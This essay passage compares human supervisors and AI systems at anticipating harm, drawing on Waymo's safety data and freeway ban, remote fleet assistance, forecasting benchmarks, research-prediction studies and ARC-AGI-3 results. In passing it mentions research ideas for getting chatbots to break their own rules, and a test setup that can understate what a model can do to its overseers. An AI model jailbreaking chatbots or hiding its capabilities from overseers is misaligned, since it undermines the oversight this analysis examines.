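The recordings of driver-initiated takeovers on ordinary journeys could not show whether the car would have handled the situation without the driver. Waymo has tried to answer this for its own cars, most of which still had a trained operator at the wheel in 2019. After each takeover that year, it simulated what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 29 simulated contacts over about 6.1 million miles, or one per 210,000 miles.

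In one simulation, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The simulated car predicted that the truck would enter its lane and braked fully, slowing from 44 to 31 miles an hour, but the human operator had done better. The simulations had to assume how other road users would have behaved, most of the predicted contacts were minor, and the cars are now seven years out of date. Still, the simulations give unusually direct evidence of what supervisors added.

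Waymo's cars carry passengers without a human driver. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

The human drivers in this comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If, hypothetically, an alert, sober driver would have avoided 60 of their 100 crashes, an automated car with only that driver's skill would have avoided them too. Avoiding human lapses would then account for 60 of the 82 crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. The real split is unknown. The figure is good evidence that the cars are safer than ordinary drivers, but it doesn't show whether they detect danger earlier than an attentive driver.

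It also makes human supervision much harder to justify, because an attentive operator in every car would have only 18 crashes left to prevent and would cause some new ones by taking over needlessly.

### Closed roads

Waymo's cars have had more trouble with roadworks. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. One had also tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused all its freeway service, which covered five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said there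 had been no collisions or injuries.

Most drivers know to stay behind a patrol car that is holding back traffic, even if there is room to pass, and can guess that workers or debris may be on the road ahead. A self-driving car that treats the patrol car as slow traffic lacks this contextual judgement. A count of injury crashes will not reflect this failure unless somebody gets hurt.

People also drive into closed lanes by mistake, so without a rate for human drivers, the incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are worse at this. But the cars all run much the same software, so one car misreading a row of cones is a strong hint that others will, which is not true of human drivers. The fault was therefore fairly easy to foresee after the first few incidents, at least for someone watching the whole fleet.

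The DMV's ban is an example of human anticipation, since the department acted on early signs before anyone had been injured. It did not have to react quickly, because it set a limit in advance instead of trying to stop each car at the cones. It is less clear whether the ban prevented harm. If passengers switched to ordinary taxis on the same freeways, and Waymo's safety advantage also holds there, the ban put some of them in more danger.

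### Help from a distance

Waymo still uses people to supply context. According to the company's 2024 description of its remote staff, called fleet response, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends them a question with live video. They can confirm that a lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path. The software then evaluates the answer and controls the steering and brakes throughout.

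This division of labour avoids the speed problem. A remote worker who had to steer over a mobile connection would need to react within a second or so, but one who answers questions can take half a minute while the car waits. Her answer may also help other cars, because the company can pass a closure she has marked to every vehicle heading that way.

Having cars ask people for help requires few people as long as questions are rare. If 1,000 cars each ask for one minute of help four times in a 20-hour day, they create 4,000 minutes of work, which would occupy about 3.3 people on average. But a new closure on a busy road could make 30 cars ask within a few minutes, and a car waiting for an answer on a freeway may have to stop in a dangerous place.

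The main weakness of remote assistance is that the car usually has to request it. If the car misclassifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts a request, even if a remote operator would have given the right answer. The drivers in Munich who hit pedestrians while waiting for a takeover request had the same problem, but they could see the road, while remote staff normally see it only after the car has contacted them.

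### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments record what people and AI systems expect to happen, which nobody does for drivers on the road. Participants give probabilities for events, and the organisers score them later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not.

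ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In October 2025, the best AI system had a Brier score of 0.102, and the superforecasters' score was 0.017 better, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute expected AI to close the gap in November 2026.

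Several systems drew statistically level with superforecasters sooner than that, by July 2026, as the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models that search for news and break each question into smaller ones. It also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and depend less on looking up data.

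The evidence on human forecasters is fairly limited. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust its comparisons with later systems, which answered different questions. *The copier line*, a reanalysis of the scores, counts only 57 resolved market questions for superforecasters, against 521 questions generated from data series, yet the two sets of questions carry equal weight in the overall score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the resolved questions favour short time horizons. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

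Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
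| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last season was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the individual rankings. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result also depends on choosing good bots.

These tournaments test only some of the skills a supervisor needs, because the organisers choose which events to predict and define what would count as a yes. A supervisor has to realise that there is something to predict. Her decision also depends on a conditional forecast of what will happen if she lets the machine carry on and what will happen if she stops it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions but lists conditional ones among the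 remaining challenges.

### Judging which research will work

Choosing a research project also involves forecasting, and a mistake can waste months. Two comparisons of people and AI at this task seem to contradict each other.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

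*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI system at predicting which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its own rules, would do better on a set of tests. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, the system was right 64.4% of the time, while five experts voting together on each pair were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance.

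The tasks differ most in what counts as the right answer. Wen and colleagues used the measured results of experiments. Baig and colleagues used the preferences of experienced researchers, because nobody had carried out the proposals and no experiment could soon settle some of the safety questions. Their 77% figure therefore measures agreement among experts, not whether the experts were right. If the experts' choice was the more successful proposal 60% of the time, a model that always picked the more successful one would score only 60% on TASTE.

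Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed with held-out colleagues 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. For an ordinary pair of proposals, therefore, one expert's preference is a weak predictor of another's.

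When two proposals answered the same question, the models also gave too much weight to how well each answered it, even though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs drawn from different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. A model that reliably scores below chance on such pairs can distinguish the proposals but favors the ones that experts like less. Developers could probably fix that more easily than an inability to distinguish them.

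The studies also differ in training. Baig and colleagues tested models that had not been trained for the task, while Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This raised its accuracy on the full set of 1,585 test pairs from about 52% to 77%. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for intuition seem to apply to machines as well, since the model learned to predict once it had thousands of examples with clear outcomes. Such examples are not hard to collect in machine learning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extracted 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards.

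I would put more weight on the system's 77% than on its victory over the experts.

The system picked the better idea in 29 of 45 pairs (64.4%) and the experts in 22 (48.9%), a difference of seven pairs. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, reached 60%, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. But they often favoured the idea with more complicated mathematics when it was the worse one, a mistake the system mostly avoided.

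The comparison suggests that machines will first overtake human supervisors at anticipating harm where outcomes are plentiful and easy to measure. A company with records of a million agent runs, each marked as harmful or harmless, could train a model to spot the early signs of harm, but it could not do this for a kind of harm that has happened only twice.

### A lead that lasted six months

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a human advantage can shrink. It is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. This takes a kind of foresight, because players can plan only once they can predict what each move will do. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*).

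On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. Less than six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100%. The table shows this result and two later ones on two setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. The adapted scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models.

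| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead in another way, by needing fewer moves to learn a game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, on the adapted setup, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The players were about 500 members of the public, not expert gamers, but ARC Prize had designed the test around what people can do, removing or revising any game that proved too hard for them.

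The gap between the two setups matters to anyone who uses a test to decide where a model needs watching. A supervisor who saw only the 62.7% result might have concluded that people were still well ahead, even though the same model could do almost everything when it had a better memory of its own reasoning.

The games have fixed rules, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* stresses that people and models received identical information. The lead that people lost was therefore in drawing conclusions from the same evidence, like the radiologists' lead over the eight algorithms. A remote worker who knows why the police are holding back traffic instead has information that the car lacks, and this advantage ends once someone gives the car that information.
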